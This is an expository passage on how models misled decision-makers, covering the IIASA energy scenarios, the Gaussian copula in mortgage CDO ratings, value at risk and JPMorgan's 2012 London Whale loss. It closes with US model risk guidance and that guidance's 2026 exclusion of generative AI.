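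Wynne argues that scientists can claim authority in two ways. They can say that their data and methods are open for anyone competent to check, in which case they must let others repeat the work. Or they can say that their work is a craft, dependent on trained judgement that outsiders have to trust, in which case they need a record of having judged well. Wynne thinks the energy study's team wanted the benefits of both claims without the obligations of either. The team stressed computers, numbers and objectivity when addressing governments, but when someone checked the numbers, the study's defenders said that experienced analysts had never relied on the models very much.

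He does not accuse the team of dishonesty. Governments wanted knowledge that looked certain, but the world's energy future was such a broad question that the team had to rely heavily on judgement. The analysts also shared values that they took for plain facts. They set out to study only the technical side of energy, so they did not see that choosing which limits to include was partly a political decision.

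In an established science, colleagues who know how the work is really done can restrain exaggerated claims, often informally. Wynne argues that studies like this one had no such community because they covered too many disciplines. An economist could check the costs and a geologist the coal reserves, but nobody was responsible for checking whether the models added anything. The institute did have a review procedure, and Basile's 1980 description of the models carries a notice that the institute's research reports were "independently reviewed". But the detailed documentation that Keepin used came out only in 1982, after the main book, so one earlier critic of the models had to work without it.

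The study's size may have made matters worse. Häfele cited its 140 scientists as a reason the team could not hold a one-sided view. Yet many of these scientists had little or nothing to do with the scenarios, and according to Keepin, a good number disagreed with how the team made them.

Wynne also explains why the word "iteration" misled people. In a true iteration, a fixed rule compares the output with a standard and corrects the input, regardless of what the analyst wants to see. The team instead looked at the output, changed the inputs by judgement and ran the models again until it was satisfied. This can produce a sensible result, but it cannot correct the analysts' biases, because the analysts decide when to stop.

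### The team's replies

Häfele and Hans-Holger Rogner, another member of the team, replied in 1984 in *A Critical Appraisal of the IIASA Energy Scenarios?* that Keepin had "colossally" misunderstood what energy models are for. They wrote that physicists use models to predict and economists use them to extend recent trends a few years ahead, but the IIASA team used its models only to keep a large number of assumptions consistent with each other. The models were also just one part of the study, and their inputs came from other groups that had spent years examining energy resources and the obstacles to developing them. The limit on coal, for example, took account of what Europe's mines could produce, which countries would export, and how much coal the harbours could handle. After all this work, the final calculation was bound to look easy. They considered the informal judgements between model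 runs "a virtue, not a vice".

Much of this is reasonable. A limit on coal production that experts have worked out carefully is better than a guess, and somebody has to check that the world's oil imports do not exceed its exports. But the reply concedes Keepin's first finding. If the conclusions came from the experts' inputs, they were the experts' opinions, and the models provided no separate evidence for them. Consistency is also a weak test, because wrong assumptions can be consistent with one another.

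Häfele and Rogner argue that the models discovered that the world had very few workable ways to meet its energy needs. Schrattenholzer (1984), another member of the team, unintentionally undermines this claim in *Experience with the Operation of an Energy Model Set*, recalling that in the late 1970s it was hard to make supply meet demand at all. The team therefore raised the limits on supply and lowered the projections of demand until the two just overlapped, which left "very little room for optimization". If so, the range of solutions was narrow because of the team's own adjustments.

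The two sides also disagreed over the figures for the model's sensitivity. Häfele and Rogner put Keepin's changes for North America into MESSAGE and ran it again, which took about five minutes. They also found his 7% figure misleading because it compared total coal use over 50 years with the total limit, while the yearly limit for 2030 had to rise by almost 40%.

| Low scenario, United States and Canada | Nuclear cost | Coal limit in 2030 | Nuclear electricity in 2030 (GWyr) |
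|---|---|---|---|
| Original | unchanged | unchanged | 491 |
| Team's first rerun | +16% | +7% | 160 |
| Team's second rerun | +16% | about +40% | 17 |
| Keepin's calculation | +16% | about +40% | 0 |

The team was right that a 40% increase is not a minor change, and that nuclear power would not have disappeared with an increase of 7%. The model also kept track of the coal limit better than Keepin's hand calculation did, which supports the claim that it was useful for bookkeeping. But in the team's own first rerun, a 16% rise in cost, with slightly more coal, removed two-thirds of the nuclear electricity and cut breeders from 301 GWyr to 37. The real costs of energy had just changed by much more than 16%, so this model gave no grounds for calling the nuclear result robust.

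Häfele and Rogner reply that linear programming is well known to switch from one solution to another at the slightest difference in cost, and that Keepin had merely rediscovered this. They defend the breeders on other grounds. They argue that ordinary reactors would use up the world's uranium by about 2020 or 2030, and that the team did not want a scenario that left the world without reactor fuel just after its final year. That may have been a good argument for breeders in 1981, but it is about uranium supply, and a government could have weighed it better if the team had presented it that way.

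They also say that the scenarios were never forecasts. The publications said so before anyone had criticised them. McDonald's summary says that the team was "in no sense attempting to make predictions" and lists the political and social obstacles it had left out. But the main report also said that "our scenarios are globally comprehensive and allow for no escape." And the high and low scenarios together were a forecast, because their designers had meant them to have a 50% chance of enclosing what actually happened, according to a later paper from the institute, Schrattenholzer's *The IIASA Scenarios of 1981 Compared with the IEW Results of 1992* (1993).

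Keepin was right on the two points that mattered most for policy. The models added little to the judgements behind the energy supply figures, and the nuclear figures were fragile. He went too far in calling the inputs arbitrary. He said that his criticism did not apply to the rest of the study.

### After the criticism

IIASA itself published Keepin's appraisal, Wynne's paper and the reply as working papers, and the journal *Policy Sciences* then printed versions of all three. In the journal version of his appraisal, *A technical appraisal of the IIASA energy scenarios* (1984), Keepin still held that the study's conclusions rested on opinion. Häfele and Rogner used the same title for their reply, with a question mark added.

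The institute also changed its account of how the team had worked. In April 1983, after Keepin had begun raising his doubts inside the institute, the energy group published a new diagram of the process in a study for the European Community. The three models now had a minor place in it, and most of the loop consisted of people revising their estimates. The study used the same models and scenarios again.

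About ten years after the book came out, IIASA compared the scenarios with events. Schrattenholzer found that the low scenario had closely matched the world's total energy use up to 1990, while the high scenario had been too high. For later years he could compare the scenarios only with other experts' 1992 projections, which IIASA and Stanford University collected in a regular poll. The low scenario agreed well with most of these, but its figure for nuclear power in 2020 was at least three times the experts' middle estimate. This was its biggest error, in the part of the results that Keepin had called fragile.

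Two researchers at the institute had also built a rival model by fitting simple curves to data on how coal, oil and gas had replaced earlier fuels over the past century. Schrattenholzer points out that these curves suggested nuclear power was growing faster than any earlier energy source had, and that gas would become much more important than the scenarios allowed. *Energy in a Finite World* included this work, but the scenarios did not follow it.

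The foreword to Keepin's paper blames the controversy on both modellers and critics, for not distinguishing clearly enough between likely and desirable futures. This understates his criticism, which included complaints about missing tests and undocumented inputs. Forty years later, Lo Piano, Lőrincz and colleagues used the case in *Unpacking the modeling process for energy policy making* to show how a model can close off alternatives by making some policies look more certain than they are.

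It is unclear whether any of the sponsors responded to the criticism, or whether any government built or cancelled a reactor because of the study, though Häfele said it had shaped discussions in several governments. In an earlier case, West German researchers calculated in 1966 that breeder reactors would produce cheaper electricity than ordinary ones, and the government used this to justify spending 96 million marks on two prototypes. According to Keepin, it later emerged that someone had adjusted the inputs to favour the breeder.

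The energy study had no decision owner, because no one governs the world's energy supply. Schrattenholzer, who thought modellers should work closely with the users of their results, considered this partly lucky, because the team could not wrongly neglect decision-makers if there were none. Häfele went back to West Germany to work at the nuclear research centre in Jülich on an energy system that was supposed to burn fossil fuels without emissions.

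## The Gaussian copula and the rating of mortgage securities

In the IIASA energy study, a modest change in assumed costs could remove most of the nuclear power from the results. Before the financial crisis of 2007–08, the credit ratings of many American mortgage securities depended just as heavily on one assumed number, a measure of how strongly defaults tend to occur together. Rating agencies used this number in a formula called the Gaussian copula. Banks, insurers and investment funds bought the securities because of the ratings, usually without looking at the formula. When the securities failed, some journalists blamed the formula for the crisis.

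### Cutting a pool into layers

To make a mortgage-backed security, a bank or other lender pools thousands of mortgages and sells investors claims on the borrowers' payments. It divides these claims into layers called tranches. Losses fall on the lowest layer until it has nothing left, then on the layer above. Investors in the lower layers earn more interest because they take more risk.

Rating agencies, chiefly Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch, are private companies that grade debt by how likely it is to default or how much investors can expect to lose. Sellers of securities pay for the ratings, the best of which is AAA. In *The Credit Crisis as a Problem in the Sociology of Knowledge*, MacKenzie (2011) reports that about four-fifths of a typical security made from subprime mortgages, which are loans to people with poor credit histories, was rated AAA. Lower layers were often rated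 BBB, near the bottom of what many funds may buy, and were harder to sell.

Banks solved this problem by pooling BBB layers from many mortgage securities and cutting the new pool into layers again. Most of the resulting mortgage CDO (collateralised debt obligation) was rated AAA, although the layers that went into it were rated BBB. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which investigated the crisis for the United States, wrote that "math made it so", although this was not an obvious possibility.

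The argument for the higher rating was diversification. If a hundred BBB securities default independently, a large share of them are extremely unlikely to default in the same year, so the top layers are safe. But if they all depend on house prices, many may default at once, and the top layers are not much safer than the BBB securities in the pool.

### A formula for defaults that come together

Oldrich Vasicek, a Czech-born mathematician in California, developed the first version of the formula between 1987 and 1991. According to *The Formula That Killed Wall Street* (MacKenzie and Spears, 2014), it grew out of his work for a firm that wanted banks to swap corporate loans. Vasicek had almost no data on how often companies default together, so he used the most familiar mathematical assumptions.

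The one-factor version gives each borrower a number, *X*, which stands for the value of what the borrower owns:

*X* = √*ρ* × *M* + √(1 − *ρ*) × *Z*

*M* is the state of the economy, which is the same for everyone, and *Z* is the borrower's own luck. Both follow the normal distribution, or bell curve, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. (This is the "Gaussian" part.) The correlation, *ρ*, lies between 0 and 1 and determines how much the economy matters compared with luck. A borrower defaults if *X* falls below a threshold, which the modeller sets so that the average default rate is *p*. For a given state of the economy, the chance of default is then:

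Φ((Φ⁻¹(*p*) − √*ρ* × *M*) / √(1 − *ρ*))

Here Φ(*x*) is the probability that a normally distributed number is below *x*, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. Once the state of the economy is fixed, borrowers default independently of one another, so in a very large pool of similar loans, each borrower's probability of default is also the share of loans that default.

Suppose that 5% of loans default in an average year, which makes Φ⁻¹(*p*) equal to −1.645. In a one-in-100 bad year, *M* is −2.326. If the correlation is 0.1, the formula gives Φ((−1.645 + 0.736) / 0.949), or about 17%. If it is 0.3, the formula gives Φ((−1.645 + 1.274) / 0.837), or about 33%. (Banks call a loss threshold of this kind value at risk.)

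The table shows the effect on a layer that absorbs losses only after they exceed 20% of the pool, assuming lenders recover nothing from defaulted loans.

| Correlation | Loans defaulting in a one-in-100 bad year | Loss reaching the layer, as a share of the pool | Chance in any year that losses reach the layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 17% | none | 1 in 270 |
| 0.3 | 33% | 13% | 1 in 23 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 30% | 1 in 15 |
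| 0.8 | 84% | 64% | 1 in 13 |

The average default rate is 5% in every row. A higher correlation makes both very good and very bad years more common, which helps investors at the bottom and hurts those at the top. A layer covering losses between 20% and 30% would lose everything in the bad year at a correlation of 0.3, but nothing at 0.1.

Vasicek's version covered only whether a borrower defaults within a single period. In 2000, David X. Li, a statistician who had also trained as an actuary, published a version that covered when the default happens. Li treated a company's default like a death, and borrowed the copula, a function that combines separate probabilities into a joint one, from research on married couples. The death of one spouse raises the other's risk of dying, and actuaries had found that a joint annuity was worth about 5% less when they accounted for this.

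### Why banks used a formula they distrusted

The banks that created and traded CDOs of corporate debt used the formula every day. Donald MacKenzie and Taylor Spears, sociologists at the University of Edinburgh, studied them through 114 interviews, 29 of which were with "quants", the banks' and hedge funds' mathematical modellers. In *A device for being able to book P&L* (2014), they found that the quants were far from gullible. The inventor of a different model, asked why he found the formula unsatisfactory, joked, "I shall begin; we shall see if we run out of tape." Five of the quants gave an opinion of the formula before the crisis, and four were critical, including some who had helped to develop it.

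The quants' main complaint was that the formula did not fit market prices. Correlation is supposed to describe the whole pool, so one figure should explain the price of every layer. But traders always had to enter a higher correlation for the top layer than for the middle ones. Five interviews is a small sample, but they took place before the 2008 crisis, so hindsight could not have influenced what the quants said.

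The Gaussian copula stayed in use partly because it helped firms communicate with each other. Traders could work backwards from a CDO's price to the correlation it implied, and use that figure to compare very different CDOs. A hedge fund manager explained that two firms could agree on a correlation of 12% in the evening and adjust the price the next morning if the market had moved.

Bonuses probably mattered more. A deal usually lasted five to ten years, and traders wanted the whole expected profit to count in the first year. After the bankruptcy of Enron, an energy company that had booked such profits indiscriminately, auditors wanted valuations based on observable figures. They accepted correlations that banks had calculated from market prices using the formula, because the formula was the market standard. One quant said that a model's most important role in a bank was as "a device for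 being able to book P&L", meaning profit and loss.

The same quant explained that a better model would not have helped, because other firms would go on setting prices with the copula. A bank that hedged its risks correctly would appear to be hedging them wrongly, and might lose money for years. J.P. Morgan's own quants had developed the version that became standard, but the bank adopted it for its valuations only after everyone else had. An agency in Washington's datawars could gain by having a different model from its opponents, but in this market a rival model was a handicap. MacKenzie and Spears found only one bank that used one.

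### How the agencies rated mortgage CDOs

The agencies used simpler versions of the formula, with much worse results. MacKenzie drew on 87 interviews, 16 of them with current or former agency staff. He found that the agencies rated mortgage CDOs in two steps. One group rated the mortgage securities without using an explicit correlation. At S&P, a AAA layer had to withstand default rates like those of the Great Depression. A different group, which had specialised in corporate debt, then took these ratings as given and ran the copula almost as if each mortgage security were a corporate bond.

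S&P assumed a correlation of 0.3 between two mortgage securities of the same type, and Moody's used a similar figure. S&P had difficulty estimating the correlation from past defaults because there had been so few. According to one interviewee, S&P chose 0.3 partly because it already used that figure for companies in the same industry. It had chosen the figure for companies partly because the results resembled those of an older rule of thumb.

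Using both steps meant counting the benefit of diversification twice. Lenders had already spread each pool of mortgages across the country, so local problems largely cancelled out. The main risk left was a nationwide fall in house prices, and combining a hundred such pools did little to reduce it.

In about 2006, some CDO specialists at one rating agency estimated the correlation between the BBB layers of mortgage securities out of curiosity. They used Vasicek's model to simulate defaults in the underlying mortgages, worked out how often the BBB layers would fail together, and got a correlation of about 0.8. They never wrote it up, because mortgage CDOs were not their responsibility and they thought their method simplistic. Another interviewee thought that even a correlation of 0.5 would have made CDOs of BBB layers unprofitable to create.

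A similar product, the "CDO-squared", supports the view that the division of labour mattered. It was a CDO made from layers of corporate CDOs. One group at each agency handled both steps and analysed the underlying companies directly. This made the product less profitable, and its market remained far smaller than the market for mortgage CDOs.

The default rates S&P put into its model were also far too low. The table compares the three-year rates it assumed in June 2006 with the actual rates, as of July 2009, for subprime securities issued from 2005 to 2007.

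| Rating | Assumed to default | Had defaulted |
|---|---|---|
| AAA | 0.008% | 0.1% |
| AA | 0.042% | 8.2% |
| A | 0.088% | 29.2% |
| BBB | 0.488% | 56.1% |

With S&P's assumed default rate for BBB securities, the one-factor formula gives a result this bad a chance of roughly one in 3 million if the correlation is 0.3, and about one in 700 if it is 0.8. A better estimate of the correlation would have made the disaster conceivable, but still surprising. The agencies' records of subprime defaults went back only to the 1990s, a period of almost continuously rising house prices.

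### When the agencies overrode their models

The agencies did not always follow their models. Griffin and Tang (2012), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, examined 916 CDOs and found that a leading agency had often made the AAA layer larger than its main model implied. The adjustments were biggest where the model allowed only a small AAA layer, and CDOs with bigger adjustments later suffered worse downgrades. In a working paper version, Griffin and Tang calculated that AAA layers were on average 12.1% larger than the model implied.

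*Rating Shopping or Catering?*, a study of competition between the agencies, found that S&P and Moody's typically disagreed considerably about correlations, and even about the quality of the assets in the pool, yet their AAA layers were usually the same size. This suggests that the models probably didn't determine the size. AAA layers rated by both agencies were also more likely to default than those rated by only one, though investors might have found a second rating reassuring.

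MacKenzie is reluctant to blame all this on greed. He found no clear evidence that the agencies saw the danger in mortgage CDOs and ignored it to earn fees, and he thinks they chose a correlation of 0.3 mostly out of organisational routine. The figure could even look cautious at the time, since one study of losses on mortgage pools from 1995 to 2002 had found an average correlation of 0.06. His account plausibly explains the correlation figure but not the enlarged AAA layers, which more likely resulted from pressure to win business.

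### Did a formula cause the crisis?

The best-known attack on Li's formula is *The formula that killed Wall Street* (Salmon, 2009), published in Wired magazine in February 2009. Salmon wrote that the formula would be remembered as "instrumental in causing the unfathomable losses". The Financial Times followed in April with "The formula that felled Wall St". A course page at KTH, a Swedish technical university, lists both articles as reading.

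Salmon argued that the formula reduced a complicated relationship to one constant. Bank managers who could not follow the mathematics could understand a single number, and they were making too much money to listen to warnings. Whenever banks asked Darrell Duffie, a finance professor at Stanford, he told them the formula was unsuitable for valuing securities or managing risk. Salmon also wrote that the correlations came from less than a decade of market prices for default insurance, a period in which house prices soared.

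The article is fairer to Li than its headline. It quotes his 2005 remark that "very few people understand the essence of the model", and cites Kai Gilkes, a former rating agency analyst, who said that Li could not be blamed. Gilkes added that if the agencies had allowed for falling house prices, they would never have rated a single mortgage CDO.

MacKenzie and Spears reject the focus on Li. By the time of the crisis, the agencies had only partly moved from the older one-period models to versions like his, and the change made little difference. The agencies based their mortgage correlations on judgement and on records of their own past rating changes, not on market prices as Salmon's account implies. The bank departments that used Li's kind of model lost money, but not enough to destroy a global bank. The ruinous losses came from mortgage CDOs, on which Citigroup lost $34 billion, the insurer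 AIG $33 billion, Merrill Lynch $26 billion and the Swiss bank UBS $22 billion.

MacKenzie and Spears put less weight on the formula than on the split between the rating agencies' two groups, the use of default rates from good years, and the habit of treating mortgage securities like corporate debt. People made each of these choices, and the same formula with other inputs would have given most mortgage CDOs much lower ratings.

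Blaming the formula also excuses the people who exploited it. S&P allowed anyone to download its rating program, so a bank could test a CDO before submitting it. Two interviewees described using optimisation software to find the highest-yielding pool that would still earn a large AAA layer. The highest-yielding securities are generally those the market considers riskiest. Publishing a model is normally a safeguard, but the outsiders with the strongest reason to study this one were the sellers, who profited from its mistakes.

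The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission warned that people on Wall Street and in Washington might be tempted "to suggest that no one could have foreseen or prevented" the crisis. Blaming a mysterious formula makes that suggestion easier to believe.

### Ratings as rules

In 2009 MacKenzie asked a senior figure at a firm that managed mortgage CDOs which correlation model it had used. MacKenzie got a blank stare, because the firm had no model of its own. Like many buyers, it had left the analysis to the rating agencies.

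Law and custom encouraged investors to rely on credit ratings. MacKenzie cites a 2007 survey that counted more than 100 US federal laws and 50 regulations incorporating them. Of the American fund managers surveyed, 74% could not buy anything below a minimum rating. Banks could also hold less capital against highly rated securities. A rating was formally only an agency's judgement, but these rules gave it an authority that the agency alone could not. They also shifted responsibility away from fund managers, because a manager who bought a AAA security had complied with the rules even if it later collapsed.

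Some buyers valued a AAA rating even when they didn't believe it. Before the crisis, a rating agency employee told investors that a complicated product rated AAA by another agency deserved a BBB. They agreed, but still welcomed the AAA because it reduced the capital they had to hold.

Others did believe it, including traders at Morgan Stanley who expected subprime mortgages to fail. They had bet $2 billion against BBB mortgage securities and had to make regular payments until the bet paid off. To cover these payments, they sold default insurance on about $16 billion of AAA layers of mortgage CDOs. These CDOs consisted largely of the kind of BBB securities they were betting against. The mortgages failed as expected, but the traders lost $9 billion on the trade because they had insured the AAA layers.

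Mortgage CDOs also drove out the investors who had been checking the loans independently. Investors in BBB layers, who had their own money at stake, used to ask for the records of individual mortgages, spend up to a week reviewing them, and sometimes demand changes to the pool. By 2006, CDOs were buying about 90% of these layers. Their managers often had less than a day to look at the loans, and they needed to buy something to earn their fees.

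### What happened to the agencies

From July 2007, Moody's and S&P downgraded most of their AAA ratings on mortgage securities and CDOs to junk, according to a US Senate subcommittee's report, *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*. The downgrades brought down the market for these securities. The report's reasons for the bad ratings include inaccurate models, but also the agencies' drive for market share, pressure from investment banks, and a shortage of staff and resources.

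At a hearing of the inquiry commission in June 2010, Moody's chief executive would not say he was sorry, HuffPost's *FCIC Testimony* reported. Gary Witt, a former Moody's managing director, noted in his statement to the same commission (*Statement of Gary Witt*, 2010) that Congress was about to give the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial markets regulator, more power over the rating agencies. The resulting law, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, also required federal regulators to remove their reliance on credit ratings from their rules. Private funds could still write minimum ratings into their own mandates, and sellers could still pay for ratings.

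S&P agreed in 2015 to pay $1.375 billion to settle lawsuits by the US Justice Department and a group of states over its ratings. Moody's agreed to pay almost $864 million in a similar settlement in 2017. Neither company admitted breaking the law, and the people who had chosen the correlations or enlarged the AAA layers paid none of the money.

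## Value at risk and JPMorgan's 2012 trading loss

Credit ratings helped to decide how much capital, meaning shareholders' money that can absorb losses, a bank had to hold against a mortgage security. For the shares, bonds and derivatives that banks trade every day, regulators let large banks calculate the requirement with their own models. These models produce a figure called value at risk (VaR), the loss a portfolio should exceed only rarely over a stated period. JPMorgan Chase did much to popularise VaR by publishing its method in 1994. In 2012 the bank's new VaR model halved the reported risk of an office that went on to lose about $6.2 billion.

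### What value at risk measures

Suppose a portfolio's daily gains and losses follow a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of $10 million. There is a 1% chance of a result more than 2.33 standard deviations below the average, so the portfolio's one-day VaR at 99% confidence is $23.3 million. The portfolio should lose more than that on about one trading day in a hundred.

VaR doesn't measure how far losses can exceed it. A trader who sells insurance against a rare event might earn a small premium on most days and lose $1 billion on one day in 200. The big loss has a 0.5% chance of happening on any day, which is below the 1% cutoff, so the 99% VaR doesn't include it.

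Banks also have to estimate the size of price movements from past data, and data from a calm year produce a low VaR. A one-day VaR is a poor guide to the possible losses on a position so large that the bank would need weeks to sell it and would push the price down by selling.

### Counting the bad days

The Basel Committee, in which banking supervisors from the main financial countries agree common standards, decided in 1996 to let banks use VaR models to set capital for their trading. A bank generally had to hold at least three times its VaR, measured over ten days at 99% confidence. This gave it a reason to prefer a model that produced low VaR figures, so the Committee added a test. In *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996), it told supervisors to compare each day's VaR with the next day's profit or loss and count the "exceptions", days on which the bank lost more than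 its VaR. The test used one-day figures because a bank's portfolio changes too much over ten days for a fair comparison.

A year has about 250 trading days. If the model is accurate, each day has a 1% chance of an exception, so the bank should expect 2.5 exceptions a year. If the days are also independent, the chance of exactly *k* exceptions is C(250, *k*) × 0.01ᵏ × 0.99²⁵⁰⁻ᵏ, where C(250, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* days out of 250. This comes to 8.1% for no exceptions, 25.7% for two and 6.7% for five.

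Supervisors therefore can't treat five exceptions as proof that a model is bad, or four as proof that it is good, so the Committee divided the results into three zones. The table shows the chance that a model lands in each zone, depending on the share of days on which losses actually stay within its VaR.

| Days the model really covers | Green (0–4 exceptions) | Yellow (5–9) | Red (10 or more) |
|---|---|---|---|
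| 99%, as intended | 89.2% | 10.8% | 0.03% |
| 98% | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 97% | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |
| 95% | 0.5% | 19.0% | 80.5% |

If daily gains and losses follow a bell curve, a model that covers 97% of days instead of 99% produces a VaR about a fifth too low. It still has a one-in-eight chance of a green result.

In the green zone the multiplier stayed at three. In the yellow zone it normally rose to between 3.4, for five exceptions, and 3.85, for nine, unless the bank could show that its model was sound. This put the burden of proof on the bank, which is unusual among the safeguards in these cases. In the red zone the multiplier rose to four almost automatically.

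Even so, the penalty was small compared with the reward for a low VaR. A bank with a ten-day VaR of $100 million had to hold $300 million in capital. If a new model halved the VaR, the requirement fell to $150 million, and the highest multiplier, four, would have raised it only to $200 million. A supervisor could also forbid a seriously flawed model, but this was not automatic.

The test was also slow. If daily trading results follow a bell curve, a model that reports half the true risk produces about 31 exceptions a year. That many would be hard to miss, but the first ten take about four months to accumulate. Supervisors also counted exceptions for the bank's trading as a whole, which could hide one group's errors. The Basel Committee has since replaced the 1996 rules. Its later *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* covers backtesting of individual trading desks, and the new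 rules base capital on expected shortfall, the average loss on the worst days, instead of VaR.

### The alibi

In 1997 the options trader Nassim Taleb predicted, in a published debate with the finance professor Philippe Jorion, that bankers would use VaR as an alibi. After a disaster, they would use it to show shareholders and taxpayers that they had measured their risks properly, and would blame events too improbable to foresee. Jorion thought that an imprecise measure was better than none, and that calculating VaR made banks think about their risks systematically.

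The financial crisis seemed to support Taleb. In September 2009 a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives held a hearing on VaR's role in it. Taleb testified that an unreliable risk figure is worse than no figure, because people who are given one take more risk. Richard Bookstaber, a former Wall Street risk manager, explained that VaR can't reveal dangers missing from the historical data. Gregg Berman of RiskMetrics, which JPMorgan had spun off, defended VaR as one useful tool among several.

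Both sides were arguing mainly about cases where people use a model in good faith and an unlucky event follows. Three years later, JPMorgan staff replaced their value-at-risk model while its results were over the bank's risk limit.

### The London Whale

JPMorgan's chief investment office invested the bank's spare deposits. Its London traders also ran a portfolio of credit derivatives, which gain or lose value as companies become more or less likely to default. One trader, Bruno Iksil, took positions so large that other traders called him the London Whale.

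The US Senate subcommittee that had investigated the rating agencies published a report, *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades*, in March 2013. It found that the portfolio, measured by the face value of its contracts, had tripled from $51 billion to $157 billion in the first three months of 2012.

The bank had a VaR limit of $95 million for the office and $125 million for the whole firm. In mid-January 2012 the office exceeded its limit and pushed the firm over the firm-wide one. Jamie Dimon, the chief executive, and the bank's chief risk officer approved a temporary increase in the firm's limit to $140 million, and at the end of the month the office switched to a new VaR model. The office's reported VaR fell from $132 million to $66 million, which ended the breach without the traders having to sell.

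The office had started work on the new model in 2011 because it thought the old one overstated its risk, not to get round the limit. But the man who built the new model had never built a VaR model before. The bank's own task force found, in its January 2013 report, that the breach had put the reviewers under pressure to finish quickly and that they may have overlooked flaws as a result.

During the approval process, reviewers at the bank found the most important weakness. According to the trade publication CFO, an internal group that reviewed the model noted that staff did the calculations on spreadsheets, and called the process "error prone". The bank approved the model anyway and never automated the work, so employees kept copying figures by hand from one spreadsheet to another.

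Treasury & Risk's *Spreadsheet Snags* (2013), citing the bank's report, describes a formula error in one of these spreadsheets that lowered the VaR. To measure how much a rate had moved, the formula should have divided the change by the average of the old and new rates, but it divided by their sum. If a rate rises from 100 to 110, dividing the change of 10 by the average of 105 gives 9.5%, while dividing it by the sum of 210 gives 4.8%. The error therefore roughly halved the measured volatility wherever it occurred, although the task force could not say how much of the fall in VaR it explained.

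The Basel Committee had anticipated this kind of failure. Its 1996 paper lists possible reasons for exceptions, starting with threats to the "basic integrity of the model", such as a computer that divides by 250 instead of 225. But backtesting had little time to expose JPMorgan's error, because the bank used the new model for only a little over three months. The test also depends on honest reporting of daily profits and losses, and the traders were valuing their positions too favourably.

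On 13 April 2012 Dimon dismissed press reports about the trades as a "tempest in a teapot". The same day, the bank reported that the office's average VaR for the first quarter was $67 million, without mentioning that it had changed the model. On 10 May it went back to the old model, which gave an average of $129 million for the same quarter. It also announced losses of $2 billion, which grew to about $6.2 billion by the end of the year.

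### Controls on paper

JPMorgan had many controls besides the VaR limit and the model review. The table's details about the office's committee and risk managers come from CFO's summary of the bank's report, and its details about limits and prices come from the Senate report. The Los Angeles Times (2013) reported the Senate's criticism of the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the federal agency that supervised the bank.

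| Control | What happened |
|---|---|
| A risk committee for the office | It met infrequently |
| Risk managers within the office | Some did not feel independent enough to challenge its practices, and a new chief risk officer was still learning the job |
| Limits on several measures of risk | The office broke limits or warning levels more than 330 times from January to April 2012 |
| A check of the traders' prices | The checkers accepted overly favourable values, and the bank later cut its first-quarter revenue by $660 million |
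| Supervision by the OCC | The agency failed to discover the trades or investigate them properly |

The bank also had something close to a rival model, a risk measure that estimated how much the portfolio might lose in an extremely bad year. By the beginning of March, the estimate was $6.3 billion. A senior risk manager in the office called it "garbage". It was close to the final loss partly by coincidence, since it was a threshold for a one-in-1,000 year and not a forecast. Still, it should have made someone ask how a portfolio with such a low VaR could lose so much, and the new VaR model made that question easier to avoid.

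Better arithmetic would not have predicted the loss, because the old model's $132 million was a threshold for a single day and the portfolio lost money for months. But the old model would have shown the office over its limit during the weeks when the traders were adding most to their positions, so someone senior would have had to keep approving the excess.

### Who was penalised

JPMorgan could have used Taleb's alibi but mostly did not. Its *CIO Task Force Update* (2012), a set of slides for investors, called the office's "judgment, execution and escalation" poor. In January 2013 the bank announced that Dimon bore "ultimate responsibility" and had accepted it, as ABF Journal (2013) reported. The board halved his 2012 pay to $11.5 million, and he remained chairman and chief executive.

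Ina Drew, who had run the office, resigned in May 2012, and the bank recovered about two years' pay from Drew and three others, including Iksil. In 2013 the bank paid regulators in the United States and Britain a little over $1 billion in penalties. American prosecutors charged two of Iksil's colleagues with hiding losses. The charges concerned the prices, not the VaR model, and prosecutors dropped them in 2017 because they no longer trusted Iksil's evidence.

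There was more accountability in this case than in any of the earlier ones. The bank lost its own money and supervisors could demand its records, so investigators could reconstruct who had approved what. In their report, the senators still accused the bank of trying to hide the losses, and the subcommittee's chairman, Carl Levin, said the bank had "ignored limits on risk-taking, hid losses, dodged oversight and misinformed the public".

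### The 2011 guidance on model risk

American supervisors had told banks how to avoid such mistakes before JPMorgan approved its new model. In April 2011, the OCC and the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, issued guidance on model risk, the danger of losses from models that are wrong or misused. Bankers call the guidance SR 11-7, the Federal Reserve's label for it.

It asked each bank to keep an inventory of its models, with their purposes and limitations, and to have each model validated by people who had not built it and did not stand to gain from it. These reviewers were to examine the model's theory and data and compare its results with actual outcomes. The board and senior management were responsible for making sure this was done.

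The guidance's central idea was "effective challenge", meaning criticism by informed people who can get a model changed. It said this depends on incentives, competence and influence. JPMorgan's reviewers were competent enough to spot the danger of the spreadsheets, but they had an incentive to finish quickly and too little influence to make the office fix the problem before it used the model.

Such guidance is not law, but banks took it seriously. The compliance website RiskTemplate (2026) describes it as the de facto standard even for insurers and financial technology firms, which the guidance did not cover.

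### The 2026 revision and AI

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced the 2011 guidance. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) says that practices should vary with a bank's size and its use of models. It still covers validation, monitoring, governance and clear responsibilities, but it is weaker in several ways.

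The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it says that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". Its definition of a model now excludes simple arithmetic of the kind found in spreadsheets. JPMorgan's VaR model would still count because it applied statistical theory, but a bank might be tempted to treat some of the spreadsheets around a model as simple arithmetic.

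The guidance also excludes generative AI, which produces text and other content, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks by itself, on the grounds that both are "novel and rapidly evolving". *SR 26-2 lands*, a commentary by the software vendor Roval AI, points out that the guidance still says a bank's own risk management should determine the controls for such tools. The agencies also said they planned to ask for information about banks' use of AI.

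The reason given for the exclusion is understandable, because validation assumes that a model stays the same long enough to test. An AI system may give different answers to the same question, and its supplier may update it at any time. But the exclusion means that the guidance covers a conventional model for scoring loans and not a chatbot that advises a loan officer.

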